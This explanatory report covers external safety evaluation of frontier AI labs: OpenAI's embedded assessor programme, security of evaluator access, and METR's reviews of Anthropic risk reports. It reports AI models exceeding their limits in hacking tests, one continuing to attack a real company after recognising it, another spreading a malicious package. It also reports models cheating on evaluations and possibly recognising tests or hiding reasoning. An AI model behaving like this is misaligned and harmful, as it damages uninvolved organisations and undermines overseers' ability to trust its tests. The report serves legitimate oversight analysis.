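Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no attempts in the records means little if a model can plan one without leaving readable traces.

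To test the first claim, Apollo will see relevant code and data, and results from reinforcement learning, with the available reasoning and rewards. It will also be able to query checkpoints from the middle of training. Apollo had asked developers for much the same access in its proposal for training-run assessments. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the access is limited to the agreed claims, specific models and set periods. Those limits make it harder to follow a lead into an earlier model or an unrelated team's work. METR may do so in its inquiry at Anthropic, where it can read transcripts from before the incidents.

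METR has two tasks. The first is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access, though the scope is narrower than it proposed in October. The second task, which the two sides have agreed to only provisionally, is to assess OpenAI's monitoring again.

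Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment in the later stages of training, and suggest what is missing. Mother Jones reports that Transluce has access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

Goodfire will study models' internals during training and help find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It will share what it learns mainly with OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of it. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a possible sale is the sort of tie that Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to disclose.

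### What Apollo may learn and publish

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo may suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.

Under a rule called attestation, Apollo can also publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that nobody looked at the monitor's alarms for a week in August. Apollo can report the gap if the records show it. Otherwise, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

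OpenAI has a fair reason for this rule, since employees can be mistaken or may know only part of a story. But conversations are most useful for finding problems that leave few records, such as staff ignoring alarms or managers discouraging questions, and the rule gives OpenAI the most control over these findings.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It may not do either merely because the information is unfavourable. If the two disagree, Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them, but the evidence remains unpublished.

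The table compares these terms and those that METR has at Anthropic with what each chief executive pledged.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge in September | Ongoing access, with permissions comparable to those of internal risk teams | "Employee-like access" to internal systems |
| Evaluators on site | Six | Six |
| Length | Ongoing, according to the pledge | Four months |
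| Access granted | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk teams | Material relevant to four agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
| What the company can hold back | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information whose release is infeasible, risky for security or harmful to intellectual property |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves the employees; Apollo can suggest others |
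| Publication | Without Anthropic's approval, subject to narrowly defined redactions | Two reports, subject to redactions of confidential information |
| If evaluators object to a redaction | They can question it publicly | They can explain how it affects their conclusions |

Apollo's terms don't meet Altman's pledge under any ordinary meaning of "employee". Its evaluators differ most clearly from employees in their contact with staff and their freedom to follow unexpected leads. Still, OpenAI is hosting four groups with different skills, and Apollo can publish its own conclusions, whereas SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

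### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said in an NPR story that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that outsiders need to hear from employees because "they tell you what you're missing". An evaluator reading staff chats might find a complaint about a problem that nobody had reported.

OpenAI has some reason to keep outsiders out of its Slack. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that internal messages mix safety discussions with personal information and unrelated business plans, and that staff may move sensitive discussions elsewhere if they know outsiders are reading. For Apollo's four claims, training records are probably more useful than Slack messages, which would be more valuable for finding problems nobody had listed in advance.

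Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company dismissed him, also criticised the programme. According to the summary of his X post in Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, he said the programme contradicted Altman's pledge and treated auditors like contractors hired for particular tasks. The contractor comparison fits Goodfire best and METR less well, because METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines.

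Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because the assessors are credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. But he judged that it did not meet Altman's earlier pledge, which was stronger than the company's promises under the White House Accord. He noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the Accord promises without mentioning Altman's pledge, and he took this as a sign that the company might be retreating from it. He still hoped the pilot would lead to something broader.

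OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learned informally. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access and disclosure.

The lack of an agreed industry standard may explain why OpenAI started small, but not why Altman promised more. OpenAI still had several proposals and a working example to draw on by November. GovAI had published its detailed design in September, and the AI Evaluator Forum had set out minimum conditions for a credible assessment. In October METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, and Anthropic had put its own arrangement into practice.

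### The dismissals at OpenAI

Six weeks before the programme began, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that they had left. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that the company said its investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

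The three gave their own account a week later. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR had been his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

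Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he called the stated reason a pretext and invited OpenAI to send the three any specific concerns. Wang warned that remaining employees would conclude that working closely with outside safety groups could get them fired.

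The researchers also published a letter to OpenAI's board members and several of its safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and protect open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

OpenAI answered on 9 October in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It agreed with the letter on monitoring, said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and declined to discuss individual cases.

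The two accounts partly agree. OpenAI says the case concerned the handling of sensitive information, and two of the researchers say OpenAI raised their contacts with outside safety groups. They disagree about whether those contacts broke a rule and whether they were the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence that could settle this, and the researchers say they never received it. A company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone and still be unable to discuss it in public. But unless other employees know what the three were dismissed for, they can't tell which conversations with evaluators are safe.

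Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. METR is one of the four assessors in the November programme, so OpenAI did not cut it off. It is much harder to establish whether staff became more cautious, because people who decide not to speak leave no record of that decision.

Evaluators would learn less if staff were cautious about what they told them. One OpenAI researcher's remark about training gave the Hugging Face investigators a possible explanation of why the agents had cooperated. An employee who is unsure of the rules may not make such a remark, and the evaluator won't know to ask about it.

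An OpenAI employee who wants to tell Apollo about a problem may have to let the company learn of the contact before they can discuss the problem itself. This requirement may discourage leaks of trade secrets, but it is also likely to discourage someone whose concern is about their own manager. The private interviews METR proposed would remove that obstacle, though employees would still have to trust the company not to punish them if it later worked out who had spoken.

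## Protecting the model and the public while outsiders test

Developers limit what outsiders can see partly because every extra person, account and computer with access to a model gives a thief another way to steal it. This justifies only some of the limits that evaluators complain about. Testing can also endanger people unconnected to the developer or the evaluator. In 2026 several companies found that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests.

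### The developer's case

Theft of the weights is the worst outcome for a developer, because the thief can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copy. The closest thing to a precedent involving outside testers is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta gave the model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the complete model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

A rival can also gain a great deal without the weights by learning how the developer trained the model. Evaluators may learn this during in-depth work, and they may also test competitors' models or later join one of those companies.

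Giving evaluators a version of the model without refusals or filters also creates a risk of misuse, because anyone who stole an evaluator's login could use that version for a cyberattack.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert set out the risks of each kind of access. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. It draws on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier developers, and on three online workshops between October and December 2025.

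Their Access–Risk Matrix rates combinations of access and risk. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access, a medium rating means the access helps noticeably, and a low rating means it contributes little. The table shows the ratings for five of the risks, with a dash where the matrix gives no rating.

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Copying of methods | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
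|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| System settings | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
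| Tools and connections around the model | – | – | – | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

The ratings are expert opinion, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and none of the paper's real-world examples involves an evaluator stealing a closed model.

Even letting outsiders question a model carries some risk, because a rival can use the answers to train a copy, a method called distillation. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this in 2025. But the accusation concerned the interface that OpenAI's paying customers use, so restricting a handful of evaluators would do little to prevent distillation.

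The paper counts fine-tuning as a change to a model's internals, which it rates as the riskiest type of access overall. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so a careless or malicious tester could create a dangerous copy. The risk of tampering is much smaller if evaluators work on a separate copy that customers never use and the developer deletes afterwards, but the matrix doesn't distinguish this from changing the model customers use. It also has no row for helpful-only models, although a criminal might want one more than anything else an evaluator handles.

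### Contracts, accounts and logs

Most protections are common in other industries. A contract can name the people who may take part, require them to destroy data afterwards, and require the evaluator to report any breach. Hurel and colleagues also suggest screening staff and assessing the evaluator's security before granting access.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how an evaluator applies such rules. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only researchers evaluating that model can query it or read its answers. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions. METR also warns them not to say that it lacks access to a particular model, because such answers help outsiders work out which models it can access.

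Developers can let evaluators study source code or training records in a reading room, using company computers and taking no copies away. OpenAI imposed similar conditions on the researchers who examined its monitoring system. A reading room protects files well, but evaluators can still remember what they read.

Under the principle of least privilege, each account can do only what its user's task requires. Someone who reads training logs doesn't need permission to download weights. Accounts should also expire automatically, because an intruder can use a forgotten login long after a test ends.

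Audit trails record what each user did, so developers can search them for suspicious patterns, such as many systematic questions whose answers might be used to train a copy of the model. But the trails also show the developer an evaluator's test questions. If those questions end up in training data, the next model's score may rise without the model becoming any safer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly.

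Developers can also let evaluators request analyses of a model through an interface, without giving them the weights. For example, an evaluator might ask how active a pattern linked to lying was while the model answered a question, and receive a single score. But the evaluator has to trust that the developer ran the right analysis on the right model.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing tries to remove the need for that trust. It relies on chips that can run software in an enclave, a protected area whose contents stay hidden even from the machine's owner. A test would go roughly as follows:

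1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software that will run.
2. The chip loads that software into the enclave and issues an attestation, a signed statement identifying exactly what it loaded.
3. Both sides check the attestation. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in encrypted questions and test code.
4. The test runs inside the enclave, and only the agreed results come out.

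*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), extends this idea to a model's internals. In its proposed "glass-box" architecture, an instrumentation interface inside the enclave would let evaluators measure what the model computes without seeing the weights. Any data they took out would pass through a controlled exit, which would limit the amount to prevent anyone from reconstructing the model from its activations or gradients. A stricter limit would also leave evaluators with less raw data for checking a surprising result.

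According to the paper, the underlying confidential computing is ready for production, but the instrumentation layer is a design that still needs building and testing.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has demonstrated a similar design, which would let evaluators capture activations, steer the model and calculate gradients. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a trial on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using software from AISI that reads activations. Confidential computing made the trial 33% to 38% slower. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for the company whose enclaves Pour Demain used, so they have an interest in the result. In one set of their measurements, the activation-reading software caused a larger slowdown, making the model about 3.5 times slower even without confidential computing.

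Trials between organisations began with public material that needed no protection. In 2024, Anthropic and AISI tested the method with GPT-2, an old model, and a biology dataset, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software they used. *Attestable Audits* (2025) described a prototype that publishes attested test results in a public register, so that users can check whether they are talking to the model that passed.

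Google DeepMind and its partners went further in August 2026, using a real commercial model and unpublished questions. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on questions from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested it on its own questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions.

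This does more to prevent leaked test questions than to deepen evaluators' access. The evaluators still did black-box testing, asking questions and scoring the answers, and Flash-Lite is one of Google's lighter models. The enclave also ran on Google's own cloud, so secrecy depends on the attestation. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can't independently reproduce the exact builds of the enclave's operating system, because doing so requires private signing keys. The largest models would also need encrypted connections between many machines, which the project has not yet built.

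According to the same paper, legal agreements and code review are the main bottleneck, ahead of computing power. This could be a serious drawback just before a release. If evaluators notice something odd and want to run a new analysis, both sides may have to approve more code first.

### Two security incidents at METR

Evaluators' own security can also fail. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app largely written by an AI. A fault in the app switched off the login check, and an intruder found the server and stole a key to METR's account for public models. Over three weeks, the intruder used about $600,000 worth of free credits that the models' developer had given METR.

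METR didn't notice because it was used to heavy traffic and odd error messages from its own tests. It also had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their logins. At the time, METR's public transcript viewer had a flaw that could have exposed unpublished data, including some output from sensitive models that METR had put in the database by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

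These incidents support the developers' worry about credentials and carelessness. METR held a security certification and had described its protections in detail in February, yet a researcher bypassed those protections the following month by using a personal server. But they also show the value of least privilege. The researcher had no access to unreleased models, so the intruder gained none. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal ones and added spending alerts where it could.

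### Tests that reached real organisations

The more serious harm in 2026 came from the models under test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude was taking part in a hacking exercise built by Irregular. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

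One fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after recognising that the system was real. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

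The earliest of these attacks happened in April, and Anthropic found them only in late July. The two victims it had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything.

When several developers rely on one contractor, a single mistake can affect all of them. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. The company said that no model had broken out of a sealed environment, known as a sandbox escape, and that no problems remained open. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular attributed Meta's case to the same fault as Anthropic's.

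Google also had three cases. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, relays Google's account that Gemini got into protected systems by guessing passwords in one case and using credentials from a public repository in the other two. The model stopped each time once it determined that it had reached a real company. Google knew about the cases in July but disclosed them only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. Google said it had seen no need to publicise them because the model had done no harm and had stopped immediately. Disclosing the cases in July could have given other developers and evaluators two more months to act on the warning.

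Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and had resumed external ones by 31 August, under new rules set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In its earlier drive to improve security, it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

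Under the new rules, outside testers should by default run hacking tests without an internet connection, and confirm before every evaluation that there is none. They should also have the model look for ways out of the test environment under close supervision, confirm that each task can be solved, and use a monitor that can stop a run in real time. Tasks must be solvable because agents given impossible ones look for other ways to pass, as they did in the Hugging Face breach.

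Testers must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still applies if someone has left a connection open. If they instead write "You do not have internet access," the statement may be false, and a model that relies on it may treat real computers as part of the exercise.

Better configuration won't prevent every incident. In July Anthropic described its cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that they were online and for being willing to do harm to finish a task. AISI reported another case on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test where AISI had deliberately given it access. Tests with real internet access can show more realistically what a model would do, but they leave less protection if it misbehaves.

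### Which limits the security case supports

The evidence supports keeping a model's weights on machines that the developer controls. Evaluators rarely need their own copy, because they can fine-tune the model, read its activations or steer it on the developer's hardware. There is also a good case for keeping raw training data on the developer's premises, since evaluators can search it there.

Model versions without safeguards should be available only to named users, with short-lived credentials and strict isolation. Isolation matters most for agents that can hack, but refusing outside testers access to them would not remove the danger. The Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own testing, and the developers shared responsibility for the faults in Irregular's environments. The RUSI paper focused on people who steal or mishandle a model and largely left out models that misbehave on their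 own. Two months after it was published, developers began disclosing incidents in which models had attacked third parties.

Security is a weaker reason for hiding the chain of thought from evaluators. A rival could use that text to train its own model, but developers can limit who reads it and check the logs for bulk copying. Knowledge of training methods is harder to protect because evaluators remember it after they leave. Enclaves could reduce how much evaluators need to learn for some tests, but embedded assessors have to understand how the company works. To keep these assessors from sharing what they learn, developers depend on contracts, conflict-of-interest rules and the assessors' wish to be invited back.

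*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between possible secure auditing systems and those in use. Some of the delay is understandable because the tools for deeper access are new. But access that expires automatically, separate accounts and supervised rooms are well established, so developers that don't yet offer them to evaluators can't blame immature technology.

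Security also doesn't justify giving evaluators only a few days to test, even though their access should end when the work does. Anthropic's new checks take time too, so evaluators who get a model a week before release have to fit both the checks and the tests into that week.

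## Checking a developer's own safety argument

Outsiders can also judge a model's safety without testing it. They read the developer's risk report and the evidence behind it, including evidence the public can't see, and say whether the conclusion follows. This suits claims that no single test can settle. For example, whether a model could sabotage its developer's research unnoticed depends on its abilities, its training, the company's monitoring and the staff who read the alarms, so someone has to combine all of these into one argument.

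### How a review works

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are the best-documented examples. They follow roughly these steps:

1. Anthropic makes a claim, for instance that the risk of catastrophe from a model is very low, and breaks it into smaller claims.
2. It gives evidence for each, such as test results, monitoring records or a staff survey.
3. METR receives the unredacted text, including passages that the public version leaves out.
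4. METR questions the authors and may ask for more documents or for interviews.
5. METR sends draft comments, and Anthropic can correct mistakes, supply missing evidence or revise the report.
6. METR publishes its review after Anthropic has checked it for confidential information.
7. METR describes the redactions and states whether its conclusions depend on them.

The last step is useful because a reviewer who has read the unredacted text, unlike other readers, can tell whether a blacked-out passage hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

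In its first three reviews, METR rated most of the main claims on whether Anthropic presented the evidence clearly and whether the reasoning supported the claim. It also recorded whether it agreed with the claim. A claim can therefore be rated poorly for its reasoning even if METR thinks it is true. METR calls an issue "significant" if it adds real uncertainty but does not overturn the key conclusion, and "critical" if it makes METR disagree with that conclusion. It found no critical issues in these reviews.

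Exchanging drafts improves the developer's report, but it can also hide how weak the first version was. METR addressed this in two of its 2026 reviews by publishing one version of the review on the report it first received and another on the revised report.

### The pilot of summer 2025

Anthropic first tried this process on models it had already deployed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was described as practice for requirements the company's safety framework might later impose. It concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe.

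The pilot covered nine ways Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could lead to disaster, such as by poisoning a successor's training data or sabotaging decisions inside a government. Anthropic based its case on the general claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

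METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes work that began on 20 August. METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team and sample data from earlier alignment tests. It also had Anthropic complete an assurance checklist like the one it had used with OpenAI for GPT-5. To check the checklist answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. It completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

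Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but METR would have relied on a mistake if it had accepted the checklist without asking for details.

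METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was about reasoning that a model doesn't write out. It thought Opus 4 could in theory pursue misaligned goals, or recognise a test, almost by instinct, which would leave little trace in the chain of thought. METR considered this unlikely to create a significant risk, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited, a reason that weakens as models improve.

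An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic also added some information about how much more computation it had used to train Opus 4 than to train its predecessor. METR saw the underlying estimates but could not verify them directly. Anthropic's overall conclusion did not change.

### Claude Opus 4.6

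Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and sent METR a draft of its risk report six days later. Anthropic again claimed that the risk from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It shared five passages missing from the public version of the report and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

METR agreed with the claim but had two major objections. The first was that Anthropic relied heavily on artificial test scenarios without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them and behaved better as a result. METR also knew of misbehaviour that made it doubt how much the tests would catch. While measuring time horizons, for example, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it had looked for cheating differently in the two models.

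METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. This claim matters because finding no dangerous goals is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them.

The second objection was that Anthropic offered little evidence about the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR examined more closely two months later.

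Anthropic's private answers to METR resolved some smaller issues. In one answer, Anthropic said that its own experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR thought that publishing any of the five redacted passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic and add little to the public's understanding of the risk. But it wanted one redaction labeled more accurately, and thought some information in one passage could be made public with little downside. The redactions had little influence on its conclusions.

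Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its second review. METR still wanted Anthropic to monitor nearly all internal use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, up from 10%. METR also said it was more confident in its verdict because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

### The survey of 16 employees

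METR's most critical review, published in May, is *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It examines a different danger, that a model able to do research without people could cause a catastrophe by speeding up dangerous science or AI development. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and for any less capable Anthropic model.

Anthropic's argument started from the claim that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic inferred that the model was not close to automating AI research. The company treated AI research, the field it understands best, as an early indicator for other fields, and concluded that the risk was very low in all of them.

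Models had by then reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer show that a model fell short. Anthropic instead relied mainly on the staff survey, in which it asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

At first, three of the 16 respondents said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no respondent believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 respondents put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

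The answer options were a bigger problem than the miscount. The lowest one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same option as someone who put it at 0.1%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low.

METR also thought the survey might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Employees could read in its title and opening line that it would help decide whether the model reached ASL-4, a level at which Anthropic requires stricter protections. The label on the key table referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so any pressure in those conversations could only have made the model seem less risky. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.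 It also doubted that employees could judge these questions well, because its own controlled trials had shown that people are poor at estimating AI's effect on their work.

A better survey would still have left two gaps in the argument. First, Anthropic had not argued that AI research was a good early indicator for other fields. METR thought it probably was, but lacked the expertise in weapons and hacking to check. Second, AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. If models did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the overall direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.

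The table gives METR's ratings of four of Anthropic's claims, on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the survey count.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Presentation of evidence | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
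| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Agrees |

METR thus accepted the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model having automated any dangerous field of science. Anthropic's private evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, helped but was not enough. METR (2026) wrote in the summary of its original review that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

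METR's reasons for accepting the conclusion are sound, but a developer can't use all of them to decide on a release. Months of uneventful public use are evidence that Opus 4.6 could stay on sale. Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it released the model, and no developer will have it when releasing a more capable one. A developer needs evidence gathered before release to make that decision, and METR found that kind of evidence inadequate here.

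The review was also out of date in an important respect, because its verdict did not cover the newer Claude Mythos Preview. METR began work on 6 March and published on 8 May, three months after the release of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company first had Mythos-class models in February. By that account, Anthropic had them before METR began its review. A post by thezvi, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes Amodei's statement in full.

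METR expected Anthropic to revise the report to state that a respondent had not directly answered the key question, and to describe the assumed software improvements as "modest", as the survey had. Neither change affects the conclusion. For future surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and either a "less than 1%" option or the freedom to enter any percentage. It also suggested tracking metrics that might give earlier warning, such as spending on AI research and how efficiently the company's training methods use computing power.

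### The two reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August makes eight claims about misalignment, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist without Anthropic knowing, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This was one of METR's main concerns in both earlier reviews of misalignment risk.

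Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk. It attributed the increase to the recent incidents in hacking tests and added that its arguments would probably still support a rating of "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Two critical reviews had not led it to raise the estimate, which is reasonable to the extent that METR had accepted the earlier ratings. But METR had warned in March that the alignment tests might have missed some misbehaviour, and in July Anthropic found that its models had broken into real companies' systems.

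On 20 October, METR published its review of the misalignment section. Jurkovic and colleagues called the review relatively lightweight because they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could check whether the conclusion followed from the evidence Anthropic described, but not whether Anthropic had described that evidence accurately. thezvi wrote a week later that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

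Anthropic had meanwhile given far more access to another reviewer, an instance of its own model Mythos 5. The Next Web reports that Anthropic let it read internal Slack channels, documents and code, and then asked it to review the risk assessment. An AI reviewer can search far more material than a few people can, and Mythos 5 might notice a claim that internal documents contradict. But Anthropic trained Mythos 5, and it is one of the main models the section covers, so its review can't replace an independent one.

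METR's review of 5 November, on automated research, had a much stronger basis. It was part of METR's study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, for which METR received a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the models Anthropic had on 15 July might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. It therefore doubted one of Anthropic's conclusions, whereas in May it had accepted the conclusion but criticized the argument for it.

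Anthropic's control over publication had narrowed too. It could veto publication of the March, May and October reviews, and METR had said that it wanted to limit the company to redactions. For the November review, METR listed only redaction rights, and METR could say whether any of its findings depended significantly on redacted information.

By then, nearly four months had passed since the date for which Anthropic had judged its models. METR agreed each time that catastrophic risk was low, so none of the five reviews gave Anthropic a strong reason to withdraw a model. The changes METR recorded were to Anthropic's reports: corrected statements, added explanations and, in the pilot, a fresh look at how the company had trained its models.

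### Advice before a release

Outside advice came earlier in OpenAI's 2025 gpt-oss review, and OpenAI changed its retraining experiment before release on the advice of METR and others. The timing mattered more than usual because OpenAI could not have recalled the downloadable weights if a later review had found a serious flaw.

On 23 October 2025, METR published an account of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up (METR, *Updates*, 2026). Readers can learn more about how OpenAI used the advice from its own record of what it adopted and rejected than from a statement that it had consulted experts.

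The gpt-oss reviewers had a narrower task than METR had at Anthropic. They judged whether an experiment could reveal the worst that a user might do with the model. Such a review can improve the experiment while there is still time to rerun it. METR reviewed Anthropic's whole argument about a type of risk, including the company's own use of its models, but its reviews of Opus 4.6 began after Anthropic had released the model.

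### How much a reader must take on trust

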